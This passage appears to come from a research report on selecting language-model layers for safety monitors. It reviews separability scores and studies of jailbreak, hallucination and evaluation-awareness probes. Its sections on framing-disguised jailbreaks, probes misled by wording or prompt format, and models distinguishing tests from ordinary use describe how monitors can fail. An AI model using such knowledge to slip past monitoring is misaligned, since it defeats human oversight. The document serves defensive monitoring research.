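### Nearest-neighbour estimates of KL divergence

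The nearest-neighbour method doesn't assume Gaussian classes. To estimate D(P‖Q), the builder takes N examples from P and M from Q. For each example from P, let ε_i be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other P examples, and let ν_i be the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the Q examples. The estimate, as Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, give it, is

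D̂ = (m/N) Σ ln(ν_i/ε_i) + ln(M/(N − 1))

The density of P near an example is roughly k/(N − 1) divided by the volume of a ball of radius ε_i, and the density of Q is estimated the same way from M and ν_i. A ball's volume is proportional to the m-th power of its radius, so the logarithm of the density ratio contains the term m·ln(ν_i/ε_i). Averaging this logarithm over the P examples gives an estimate of the KL divergence.

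This works if the densities hardly change within each ball. In many dimensions, even the nearest neighbour is far away, so the assumption fails. For smooth distributions with Gaussian-like tails, Zhao and Lai prove that the bias shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/(m + 2)), apart from a logarithmic factor, where n is the smaller sample size. At that rate, halving the bias takes 4 times as many examples in two dimensions, 64 times as many in ten, and 2^2,049 times as many in 4,096. They also prove that no other method can do much better in the worst case.

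Hidden states may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. This makes neighbours closer, but it introduces another error if the builder sets the dimension m to that of the full space. If the surface has 40 dimensions and m is 4,096, the estimate is about 100 times too large.

Aksoy and colleagues chose k by splitting one class at random into two halves, whose true divergence is 0, and picking the k whose estimates averaged closest to 0. They also added noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ to keep the divergence finite. Their estimates barely changed for noise levels below about 10⁻³, even though the true divergence between two points one unit apart is 5 × 10¹¹ nats when the noise level is 10⁻⁶. The estimator can't detect structure finer than the spacing between examples, so its result depends on the sample size as well as the layer.

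On artificial images with a known divergence, the estimates were reliable when the images were 6 to 15 pixels on a side and too low when they were larger. Choosing k by splitting a class wouldn't reveal this error, because it tests the estimator only where the true divergence is 0.

### The spanning-tree estimate

Berisha, Wisler and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure*, bound the lowest possible error without estimating any densities. The builder mixes the benign and harmful examples and connects them all with a minimal spanning tree, the network of lines with the smallest total length that leaves no example unconnected. The builder then counts the lines that join a benign example to a harmful one. If there are C of them among N examples, then

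D̃ = 1 − 2C/N

½ − ½√D̃ ≤ error ≤ ½ − ½D̃

The upper bound is C/N. If the classes are identical and equally common, about half of the lines cross between them, so the bound is about 50%. If 200 lines cross among 1,000 examples, the error is between 11% and 20%. For equally common classes, Berisha and colleagues prove that both bounds are at least as tight as the Bhattacharyya bounds.

The upper bound was tested on two pairs of eight-dimensional Gaussians, one with equal covariances and one with unequal covariances. The Bhattacharyya bound had the advantage of using the true means and covariances. The ± figures show the variation over 50 simulations.

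| | Equal covariances | Different covariances |
|---|---|---|
| True lowest error | 10% | 1.90% |
| Bhattacharyya upper bound | 22.04% | 4.74% |
| Spanning tree, 100 examples | 18.23% ± 3.32 | 4.10% ± 1.10 |
| Spanning tree, 500 examples | 16.88% ± 1.51 | 2.17% ± 0.42 |
| Spanning tree, 1,000 examples | 16.46% ± 1.14 | 1.94% ± 0.29 |

The tree does better throughout, but the inequalities apply to the true divergence, not an estimate. For the pair with equal covariances, the exact upper bound is about 14.6%, so the estimate is still too high after 1,000 examples. For the other pair, the average estimated upper bound is so close to the true error that many individual estimates must have fallen below the true error. *Meta learning of bounds on the Bayes classifier error* (2015) reports a similar failure with 50 examples in five dimensions, where estimated lower bounds often exceeded the true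 error.

Eight dimensions are also very few. *Convergence Rates for Empirical Estimation of Binary Classification Bounds* (Yasaei Sekeh, Noshad and colleagues, 2018) proves that the variance falls like 1/N in any fixed dimension m, but its bound on the bias falls at best like N^(−1/(2m)). Suppose two classes in 4,096 dimensions are 2 standard deviations apart, so the lowest possible error is 16%. The squared distance between two examples of the same class averages 8,192, with a standard deviation of 181. For examples of different classes, the average is only 4 higher. The tree therefore connects different classes almost as often as it would if they were identical, and the upper bound on the error is close to 50%. The uncorrected Gaussian formula underestimates the error at 1%.

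*A Dimension-Independent discriminant between distributions* (2018) estimates the same divergence by matching examples in pairs instead of building a tree. Despite the paper's title, the method still relies on distances between examples, so it can't detect a difference that barely affects those distances.

With equal class sizes, this divergence is proportional to triangular discrimination, the measure that matches the squared loss. Even a perfect estimate would therefore rank Representation A above Representation B, although B has the lower error when the two classes are equally likely.

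### Held-out classifier scores

A builder can also train a probe on some of the examples and test it on the rest. No detector's TPR − FPR can exceed total variation (TV), so the probe's TPR − FPR on the held-out examples gives a lower bound on TV, apart from sampling error. Suppose a probe with a threshold fixed in advance detects 80% of 250 harmful test cases and flags 10% of 250 benign ones. The difference is 0.70 with a standard error of 0.03, so TV is at least 0.65 with 95% confidence. The bound holds in any number of dimensions and for any distribution, provided the test cases are independent.

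The bound can be far too low, because a probe's weights also contain noise. In the 4,096-dimensional example with a true distance of 2, a probe that uses the difference between the sample means as its weights has an error of about 33%, twice the lowest possible. *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* (2017) proves that, even with a known covariance, the error of such a probe approaches 50% when dimensions far outnumber examples. The crossnobis estimate of the squared distance for the same data is about 4 ± 0.6, which correctly implies a lowest error of about 16%. The builder can achieve an error of about 33% with the present examples, but the 16% suggests that collecting more would be worthwhile.

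A poor held-out result doesn't prove that a layer is useless. Showing that no detector could work on that layer requires an assumption about how the activations are distributed, such as that each class is Gaussian.

Probe scores can also bound KL divergence from below. For any bounded function f of the representation, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives

D(P1‖P0) ≥ E1[f] − ln E0[exp(f)]

where E1 and E0 are averages over harmful and benign cases. The trouble is the exponential, which lets a few very high-scoring benign cases determine the second average, and the sample may contain none of them. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that every method has this problem. Without assumptions about the distributions, no high-confidence lower bound computed from N benign examples can reliably exceed ln N.

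The proof replaces one in every N benign cases with a case drawn from P1. The divergence D(P1‖P0) is then at most ln N, but at least a quarter of samples of size N contain none of the replacements, so the builder can't rule them out. With 500 benign examples, the builder can't establish a divergence above 6.2 nats, and establishing 20 nats would take about 485 million examples. This limit matters in practice because D(P1‖P0) is the exponent for false alarms, and benign requests that look exactly like harmful ones cause false alarms.

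### When a closed-form score is worth computing

Held-out probe scores are also an alternative to separability measures, because they rank layers by how well the kind of detector the monitor will use performs on them. A formula based on means and covariances is still useful in a few situations.

A closed-form separability score is useful for searching over many candidates. With 80 layers, ten token positions, five regularisation strengths and five-fold cross-validation, the builder would have to train 20,000 probes. A closed-form score needs only 800 calculations, one for each layer and position, and the builder can accumulate the means and variances in one pass through the data without storing the hidden states. Full covariances take more memory, about 67 million numbers for each position and layer of Llama-3.3-70B, so a diagonal covariance may be the only practical choice for the initial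 search. The builder can then train probes on the best few candidates.

The formula also allows a fair comparison of candidates before any tuning. Otherwise, a layer can look poor simply because the regularisation strength or learning rate suits another layer better.

A third use is comparing representations when all the probes are nearly perfect. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* used cross-validated distances because its classifiers identified finger movements from brain activity with almost 100% accuracy, so their accuracies couldn't be usefully compared. Probes were also nearly perfect in Zolfaghari's study, which compared language models fine-tuned on correct answers with models fine-tuned on plausible but incorrect ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe's AUROC reached 1.000 at layer 3, but Fisher's ratio didn't peak until layer 42, where it was 767. A larger ratio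 may mean a wider margin for error, although it doesn't establish that the probe has detected the intended property.

### Splits, controls and comparisons

Near-duplicates can make held-out scores as misleading as training scores. In the example with identical classes, if every test prompt were a light paraphrase of a training prompt, with almost the same hidden state and the same label, the mean-difference probe would have a "held-out" error of about 2%. Pairs with opposite labels, such as one question with an honest and a dishonest answer, can make the probe look worse than it is when they are split between training and testing, because a probe that has memorised one member tends to misclassify the other. The builder should therefore keep all paraphrases of a prompt, and both members of a pair, together in either the training set or the test set.

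Zolfaghari found that grouping examples by question reduced AUROC by at most 0.019. In another experiment in the same study, identical or very similar activations appeared in both the training and test data, and grouped splits fixed this. Rescaling, projection and covariance estimation must also use only the training part of each split.

**Permuted labels** test the whole procedure. The builder shuffles the labels, repeats every step, including any choice of layer, and records the score. Doing this many times shows what scores the procedure produces when the labels are unrelated to the activations. For the uncorrected distance in the example, these scores would average 16.4, so a measured value of 20.4 would indicate a true squared distance of about 4. If the examples come in groups, the shuffling has to preserve the group structure.

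A shuffled-label control can't show what a probe has detected. Zolfaghari's probes scored between 0.495 and 0.500 with shuffled labels, as expected. But when Zolfaghari fine-tuned two further models on random data unrelated to honesty, a probe separated their activations with an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the first layer, so fine-tuning itself had left a detectable difference. The direction of this difference overlapped little with the honesty direction, but the original probes were so close to perfect that the comparison had limited power. On reworded questions, the honesty probes' AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari attributes this drop to the probes' dependence on wording, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with their scores above 0.99 on an entirely different question set for four of the five models.

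**Confidence intervals** should apply to the difference between two layers, because both layers read the same test prompts and their errors tend to coincide. With 200 test cases per class and an AUROC of 0.90, each layer's standard error is about 0.016. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of their difference is 0.007, so a gap of 0.02 is clear evidence that the layers differ. Treating the estimates as independent would give a standard error of 0.023, and the same gap would be inconclusive. To calculate the interval, the builder can resample whole groups of test cases with replacement, recompute both layers' AUROCs on each resample, and take the middle 95% of the differences.

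Finally, the data used to choose a layer can't also provide an unbiased estimate of its performance. If 80 layers all had a true AUROC of 0.90, and their estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.016, the best would score about 0.94 by luck. Neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the real inflation is smaller, but it grows with every position and pooling rule the builder tries. The builder should choose on a validation set and score the chosen combination once on a separate test set. The test set also needs enough benign cases to measure the false-alarm rate at which the monitor will run.

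## Tests of whether separability scores predict detector quality

A separability score is useful for choosing a layer only if detectors trained on higher-scoring layers perform better. The direct test is to compute the score and train a probe at every layer, then check on new data whether the higher-scoring layers have the better probes. Most of the evidence is less direct and comes from simulations, image classifiers and small neural networks, or from builders of language-model monitors who chose a layer by its score and reported little about the layers they rejected.

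### Simulated Gaussian classes

In *Two Effective Feature Selection Criteria for Multispectral Remote Sensing*, Swain and King (1973) wanted to know which measurements from an airborne scanner a classifier should use. They generated 2,790 artificial datasets with statistics typical of real scanner data. Each had two Gaussian classes of 1,000 observations, in one to six dimensions. For each dataset, they measured classification accuracy and plotted it against three measures of separation.

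The first measure was the divergence D, the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions, which has no upper limit. The second was the Jeffreys–Matusita distance, J = 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the Bhattacharyya coefficient. It runs from 0 to 2. The third was the transformed divergence, which also runs from 0 to 2:

D_T = 2(1 − exp(−D/8))

If the classes have the same covariance, D_T equals J. Otherwise, it is larger.

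The two bounded measures, J and D_T, had a much simpler relationship with accuracy than D did. Swain and King used a cubic curve to fit the relationship for each, but a polynomial of degree 10 for D. The datasets also lay much closer to the curve for J than to the one for D_T, so J was the best predictor of the three.

For Gaussians with the same covariance, the relationship is exact:

| Best possible accuracy | D | J |
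|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.8 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 1.12 |
| 99% | 21.6 | 1.87 |
| 99.9% | 38.2 | 1.98 |

Going from 75% to 90% accuracy adds less than 5 to D, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds nearly 17. J levels off as accuracy does, rising by 0.71 in the first case and 0.12 in the second.

J's saturation helps when a builder averages scores over several pairs of classes. Suppose a monitor has to distinguish benign requests, cyberattack requests and bioweapon requests. At one layer, bioweapon requests are 6 standard deviations from both other classes, but cyberattack requests are 1 standard deviation from benign ones. At a second layer, all three classes are 4 standard deviations apart. The average D is higher at the first layer (24.3 versus 16), while the average J is higher at the second (1.73 versus 1.40). The second layer is the better choice, because the average error for a pair of classes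 is 2% there and 10% at the first.

A bounded measure can still rank layers in the wrong order. If the classes at the second layer were 3 standard deviations apart, that layer would still have a lower average error than the first, at 7%, but its average J would be slightly lower too, at 1.35 compared with 1.40.

A monitor that only separates benign from harmful cases has one pair of classes, so there are no scores to average across pairs. Because D_T always rises with D, the two rank layers identically here, and saturation doesn't change the ranking. J can rank layers differently from D when the classes have different spreads, and the tighter clustering in Swain and King's results is a reason to prefer J in that case.

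The conditions favoured all three measures because the simulated classes were Gaussian, and 1,000 observations per class in at most six dimensions made estimation bias negligible. Swain and King simulated only two classes at a time, so their explanation of why saturation helps with many classes is inferred from the shape of the curves. The explanation agrees with earlier experiments on real scanner data, in which J was the most reliable measure and D_T a close second.

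### Choosing a pretrained image model

Choosing a layer resembles choosing a pretrained image model to adapt to a new task. Adapting every candidate takes a lot of compute, so researchers look for a score that predicts which one will do best. Pándy, Agostinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Transferability Estimation using Bhattacharyya Class Separability*, propose the Gaussian Bhattacharyya Coefficient (GBC). They run the new task's images through each model, reduce the features to 64 dimensions by principal component analysis, and fit a Gaussian to each class. The score is minus the sum of the Bhattacharyya coefficients of all pairs of classes, so less overlap between classes gives a higher score.

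They compared GBC with three other scores:

- **LEEP** uses the model's original output labels to predict the new ones, and averages the log likelihood.
- **LogME** measures how well a Bayesian linear model explains the new labels from the features.
- **H-score** multiplies the inverse of the features' covariance matrix by the covariance of the class means, and takes the trace (the sum of the diagonal). With two equally common classes, this equals the R² of a linear regression that predicts the label, so it ranks layers in the same order as Fisher's ratio.

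In the main experiment, Pándy and colleagues fine-tuned nine architectures on each of eight image datasets and compared their rankings by score and by accuracy. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The weighted version gives more importance to the best models. They also ranked target datasets for a fixed model, and repeated both tests on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel in an image.

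| Test | GBC | LEEP | H-score | LogME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine architectures, weighted | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Nine architectures, unweighted | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Subsets of target datasets, weighted | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Segmentation, choosing a source model, weighted | 0.59 | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |
| Segmentation, ranking target datasets, weighted | 0.69 | 0.62 | – | 0.08 |

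An unweighted correlation of 0.37 means GBC ranked just over two thirds of the pairs of architectures in the right order, barely more than LEEP. It was more useful for making a shortlist. GBC ranked the best architecture first for three of the eight datasets and in the top three for seven. A random ranking would put it first for about one dataset and in the top three for about three.

GBC's lead over H-score may come more from how the scores are estimated than from the Bhattacharyya coefficient. Pándy and colleagues compared several settings on one of the eight datasets before choosing the 64 dimensions and a covariance with equal variance in every direction. According to *Which Model to Transfer?*, a survey by Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2024), H-score becomes less accurate with high-dimensional features, and other researchers have developed a version with shrinkage to address this.

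The correlation of 0.82 probably overstates how well GBC measures separation. The subsets in that test contained between 2% and 100% of a dataset's classes. GBC is the negative sum of the overlaps between every pair of classes, so it tends to fall as the number of classes rises, and so does accuracy. The number of classes alone might therefore have ranked many of the subsets correctly by accuracy. It could not help rank representations for a monitor with two classes, because it would be the same for all of them.

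The larger problem is that Pándy and colleagues measured accuracy after fine-tuning the whole network, which changes the features that GBC had scored, whereas a monitor's probe leaves them unchanged. In theory, GBC gives an upper bound on the lowest possible error when the features are fixed and the classes are Gaussian, but their experiments didn't test fixed features. The properties that favour fine-tuning may also differ from those that favour a probe. Ding and colleagues describe an unresolved dispute over whether features that vary little within a class transfer better or worse. For a probe on fixed Gaussian features, more within-class variation along the probe's direction can only make the classes harder to separate.

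### Divergence and error in trained networks

Aksoy and colleagues measured separation and error in the same representation. They trained networks of seven designs on three tasks. The first was to tell whether a noisy 8 × 8 image contained a white row or a white column. The second, Yin-Yang, used points from three regions of a disc. The third was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

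For each network, the paper compares an estimated KL divergence with minus the logarithm of the miss rate. The divergence is between the network's outputs for one class and its outputs for all the others, averaged over classes. Both numbers are in bits, so a miss rate of 50% is 1 bit and 3% is about 5 bits. If the Stein exponent described single decisions, the two numbers would be equal. The paper's statement of Stein's lemma reverses the direction of the divergence. The table gives the divergence first and the error measure second.

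| Network | Binary images | Yin-Yang | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.9 / 1.0 | 3.7 / 1.0 | 8.9 / 3.7 |
| Fully connected | 7.5 / 7.3 | 4.0 / 2.6 | 14.8 / 4.6 |
| With batch normalisation | 7.0 / 6.0 | 5.8 / 4.2 | 20.7 / 5.0 |
| With dropout | 7.9 / 7.2 | 4.9 / 2.2 | 29.2 / 4.2 |
| With residual blocks | 7.8 / 7.4 | 4.6 / 2.4 | 15.9 / 4.7 |
| Convolutional | 6.5 / 6.8 | 3.9 / 2.75 | 6.3 / 1.4 |
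| Spiking | 25.1 / 7.3 | 5.0 / 1.2 | 238.0 / 4.4 |

The fully connected network was close to the Stein value on the binary images but about 10 bits worse on MNIST, where a divergence of 14.8 bits would imply a miss rate of about 0.004% and the network's actual miss rate was about 4%.

Aksoy and colleagues interpret such a gap as information the network fails to use. They treat the Stein value as a limit that no network should exceed by much, but it isn't a limit for a single observation. In their introductory example, two Gaussians with centres one standard deviation apart have a divergence of 0.72 bits, which would imply a miss rate of 61%. The network learned a threshold near the midpoint, where the miss rate is only 31%, or 1.7 bits. The close match on the binary images may therefore be partly a coincidence.

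For choosing a representation, the order of the networks matters more than the size of the gap. Spearman's rank correlation between the two columns is 0.74 for the binary images, 0.29 for Yin-Yang and 0.46 for MNIST. None of these is significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.79 with seven networks.

Choosing the network with the largest divergence would mean choosing the spiking network for MNIST. Aksoy and colleagues acknowledge that its divergence estimate may be unreliable because its internal states can take only a limited number of values. The network with the next-largest divergence is the one with dropout, which misses 5.4% of cases. The network with batch normalisation has a smaller divergence but misses only 3.1%.

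Aksoy and colleagues also gave a smaller network several Yin-Yang examples from the same class and took a majority vote of its decisions. The vote made little difference early in training, but once the divergence was large enough, it reduced the miss rate and closed part of the gap. This is broadly what the theory predicts, since Stein exponents describe how the miss rate falls over many observations. However, n independent examples have n times the divergence of one, so a vote that only reaches the single-example value leaves some of the evidence unused. Voting also discards information about how strongly each example favours a class.

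These experiments compare the final outputs of different small networks. They don't test whether divergence ranks the layers of one network.

### FrameShield and Cohen's d

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) describes FrameShield, a jailbreak detector for prompts that disguise a harmful goal by changing how they present it. For example, a user might ask for a film script in which a character explains how to cheat in an online exam. A small added network extracts the "framing" of the prompt from the language model's hidden states. FrameShield flags a prompt if its framing is unusual compared with that of about 1,200 benign prompts.

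One version of FrameShield reads the last layer. The other computes Cohen's d for each layer in the second half of the model and reads the layer with the highest value. Cohen's d is the difference between the average scores of harmful and benign calibration prompts, divided by their pooled standard deviation. The table gives the accuracy of both versions.

| Model | Last layer | Layer with highest Cohen's d |
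|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 82% | 76% |
| Llama2-7B | 58% | 80% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 76% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | 79% | 76% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 66% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 89% |

Choosing the layer by Cohen's d raised average accuracy from 73% to 81%, but lowered accuracy for Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. Farzam and colleagues suspect that the added network had trouble training on some layers of those two models. F1 also fell for both models and for Qwen2-0.5B. If the last layer was among the candidates, a perfect ranking would have done at least as well as that layer.

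The result is encouraging, but the experiment compares only two layers per model, so the chosen layer could be the best of the candidates or merely better than the last layer.

Cohen's d has the same weakness as AUROC. If the scores in each class are Gaussian, AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where d is Cohen's d, so the two rank layers identically. The narrow and scattered layers from the earlier example both have a Cohen's d of 2, but at a 5% false alarm rate, FrameShield's target, a monitor would detect 64% of harmful cases at the narrow layer and 83% at the scattered one.

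### Fisher scores and redundant layers

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, combine several layers to detect hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported answers. From the hidden state at the end of the answer, they remove the part that points in the same direction as the hidden state at the end of the question. A small neural network then classifies what remains. They score each layer by

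F = ‖μ1 − μ0‖² / (tr Σ0 + tr Σ1)

where tr Σ is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. This is not the ratio that a linear probe maximises, because it divides by the spread in every direction instead of the spread along the probe. Suppose a layer has 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and the classes differ by 2 in one of them. If the variance of another, irrelevant coordinate rises to 10,000, F falls by about 70%. The best linear probe ignores that coordinate and performs exactly as before. Zolfaghari's results suggest that real hidden states can have very unequal variances.

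Yao and colleagues found that the layers with the highest scores tended to be adjacent, so they chose layers one at a time and reduced a candidate's score if its average direction resembled that of a layer they had already chosen. They compared this method with simpler ones on Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, using the TriviaQA dataset of factual questions. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for 5, 10 and 15 selected layers.

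| Choice of layers | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layers | 84.34 | 85.06 | 86.64 |
| Highest Fisher scores | 84.92 | 86.02 | 86.42 |
| Random | 86.49 | 86.74 | 86.86 |
| Evenly spaced | 86.83 | 87.03 | 87.02 |
| Fisher score with diversity penalty | 87.27 | 87.36 | 87.42 |

Choosing the layers with the highest Fisher scores was worse than choosing layers at random, for every number of layers. The five highest-scoring layers were 19 to 23, which probably contain much the same information. The penalty solved this, and the resulting 15 layers did slightly better than all 40, which reached 86.95.

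Most of the improvement came from spreading the layers out. Evenly spaced layers, which require no labels or scores, came within half a percentage point of the best method. The Fisher score therefore added very little on this model and dataset. Yao and colleagues don't give results for single layers, so the high-scoring layers may have been individually poor, or good but redundant. Redundancy is more likely, because the last layers, which are also neighbours, did badly too.

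### Geometric measures on paired prompts

In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) combine three measures to choose layers in models that read both text and images. They compute these measures on pairs of prompts with similar wording but different intent, such as how to snipe the best deals on a shopping site and how to snipe a person. A layer is therefore less likely to score well merely because harmful prompts use different words.

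The first measure is the margin of a support vector machine, the width of the gap that a linear classifier can place between the classes. The second is the silhouette score, which for each prompt compares its average distance a to its own class with its average distance b to the other class:

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The third score is the distance between the class centres divided by the average distance of prompts from their own centre. Doubling all of a layer's hidden states doubles the margin but doesn't change the last two scores, so a builder has to rescale the layers before comparing margins.

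The combined score was highest in the middle layers. Hua and colleagues used layers 14 to 16 of LLaVA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and layers 20 to 22 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They report that these ranges also gave the strongest detection. The score was highest in the same region when the prompts were less carefully matched.

This supports using the score to find a promising range of layers, but which layer to choose within that range remains uncertain. On a third model, InternVL3-8B, one detector had its highest AUROC at layer 20 (93.0%, compared with 92.6% and 92.5% at the next two layers), while the other had its lowest there (95.0%, compared with 96.2% and 96.0%). These differences are mostly smaller than the variation between training runs.

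A network trained to separate benign from malicious prompts also reduces the hidden states to 256 numbers before the detectors read them. Hua and colleagues found that this step improved detection considerably. It can use separation that the three measures miss, so the detectors' ranking need not match that of ordinary linear probes.

### A check at every layer

Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. For each layer, they used 500 labelled prompts to find the direction that maximises Fisher's ratio, then measured its AUROC on 100 others. They chose the layer with the highest AUROC. To check the choice, they trained a logistic regression at every layer and compared the results on the remaining prompts.

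The comparison covered eight small models and five sets of prompts: social media, education, human resources, toxic language and prompt injection. In all 40 combinations of model and prompt set, the chosen layer's test AUROC was within 0.015 of the best layer's.

The score in this experiment is the held-out AUROC of a linear classifier, so the result is good evidence for choosing a layer with a quick probe on a small validation set, much as McKenzie and colleagues did by cross-validation. It doesn't show that a formula based on means and covariances would choose equally well, and such a formula would be badly biased with 500 examples and at least 768 dimensions.

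The test was also easy in some cases. For BERT on the education prompts, every layer had an AUROC of about 0.97, so any choice would have passed and the test couldn't distinguish a good method of choosing layers from a bad one. Even the word vectors before the first layer reached 0.97, so vocabulary alone almost separated the classes. Other cases were much harder. For GTE-large on prompt injection, only two of 25 representations reached 0.93, and the best reached 0.94.

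One baseline is to always use the middle layer, which needs no labels. For Llama-3.2-3B, this layer scored within about 0.01 of the best layer on all five sets. It did worse for Qwen2-1.5B on prompt injection, where it scored 0.90 against the best layer's 0.94, and for TinyLlama on toxic language, where it scored 0.76 against 0.81. Choosing the layer by validation AUROC avoided these losses.

With 50 safe and 50 unsafe validation prompts, an AUROC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03, twice the margin that Ermellino and colleagues allowed. The method could still succeed because many layers were nearly as good as the best, and because sampling errors tend to be similar across layers scored on the same prompts. A validation set of this size is large enough to avoid a bad layer but too small to rank the good ones.

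Ermellino and colleagues also claim that the chosen direction causes the model to treat a prompt as unsafe. They moved the hidden states of unsafe prompts along the probe's direction, and the probe soon classified nearly all of them as safe. But they returned the altered hidden states to the probe instead of passing them through the rest of the model. Moving a hidden state against a linear probe's weights must lower the probe's score, so the result is not evidence about how the model uses that direction.

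None of these studies compares total variation, the Bhattacharyya distance or a KL divergence at each layer of a language model with the detection rates of probes at the same layers. None tests whether a score predicts the best layer at a false-alarm rate of 1% or lower. Ermellino and colleagues come closest to this layer-by-layer comparison, but they use AUROC both as the score and to check it.

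### Overlap with the model's confidence

A layer can make a good detector because its hidden states contain information also available from the model's output, such as the model's confidence in its answer. The operator may then gain little from reading the layer, even if it separates the classes well.

How much of what a monitor detects also shows up in the model's confidence depends on the task. Oldfield, Im and colleagues tested whether monitors could detect that a hint had changed a model's answer. Confidence alone did nearly as well as the best monitors that read the original computations, so most of what those monitors could detect was already visible in the probabilities of the two possible answers.

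Yao and colleagues found a much larger difference for hallucinations when they compared their probes with a measure of the model's uncertainty about each token. On TriviaQA, their best probe had an AUROC of 90% to 92% on all four models. The uncertainty measure reached 76% for gemma-2-2b but only 52% to 55% for the other three, barely better than guessing. Token probabilities measure confidence less directly when the answer is several words long, because the probability may only be spread across different phrasings of the same answer.

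A builder can control for confidence by comparing layers on cases with similar confidence, or by treating confidence as an existing monitor and measuring how much each layer adds to it. The layer that adds the most may not separate the classes best on its own.

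## Separability when the data change

Ermellino and colleagues chose and checked each layer on prompts from the same collection, as in most studies so far. A separability score from such data reflects every difference between the benign and harmful examples, including topic, length, source and wording. Some of these differences disappear in real traffic, and a layer that scored well because of them then makes a poor detector.

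### A cue that works only in training

Suppose a hidden state has two independent coordinates. The first depends on what a prompt asks for and follows N(0,1) in benign cases and N(2,1) in harmful ones. The second depends on format. Every harmful prompt in the training set is a bare instruction and every benign one comes from a chat, so this coordinate averages 1 in harmful cases and 0 in benign ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The content coordinate contributes 2 nats to the KL divergence between harmful and benign cases, and the format coordinate contributes 50.

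The best linear probe for these data gives content a weight of 2 and format a weight of 100. On more data of the same kind, it is wrong about once in six million cases. In deployment, half the prompts in each class are bare instructions, so format no longer indicates harm. The probe still flags nearly every bare instruction and passes nearly everything else, so it is wrong half the time. A probe that read only the content would be wrong 16% of the time.

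At a second layer, the classes are 3 standard deviations apart in content and only 2 in format. The KL divergence between them is 6.5 nats, compared with 52 at the first layer, and total variation and the Bhattacharyya distance are also larger at the first. But a probe trained at the second layer has a 14% error rate in use, compared with 50% for one trained at the first.

The KL divergence of the whole state is the divergence of the format plus the average divergence of the content among prompts with the same format. If the builder collects data in which both classes have the same mix of formats, the first term is zero. The first layer then scores 2 nats and the second 4.5, which ranks them correctly.

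### Wording and trigger words

Real probes rely on such cues. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines on the last token's hidden state at the last layer of several open models. Each training set combined one collection of harmful prompts with one of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections but mostly failed on harmful prompts from other collections. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 99.4% on its own collections but detected 0.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench, two standard sets of harmful requests. The highest detection rate on either set, for any model, was 43.4%.

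To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on the original harmful prompts and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions.

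| Model | Harmful set | Original data | Cleaned prompts | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

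The cleaned prompts are all harmless, so an accuracy of 20.6% means the probe flagged 79.4% of them. Paraphrasing changed the wording but not the meaning, and it removed most of the false alarms. Trigger words such as "kill" also caused false alarms, and the probes flagged 40–80% of the harmless questions in XSTest.

This is strong evidence that phrasing alone can set off these probes, but weaker evidence that the hidden states contain nothing better. Meaning and phrasing both separate one harmful collection from one benign one, so training on that data does not favor meaning over phrasing. Wang and colleagues also found that a naive Bayes classifier using only counts of words and short phrases scored between 84% and 100% on the same data, so the task could be done without a language model. They report accuracy at a fixed threshold, so some of the probes that detected almost nothing on new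 collections may still have ranked harmful prompts above benign ones.

### Prompt format and paired data

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated format from content when testing probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova added the two missing combinations: user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and a conversational stand-in for evaluation prompts. The table gives the share of each group that a probe at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B classified as evaluation.

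| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational evaluation | Ordinary chat | Chat rewritten as benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and ordinary chat | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

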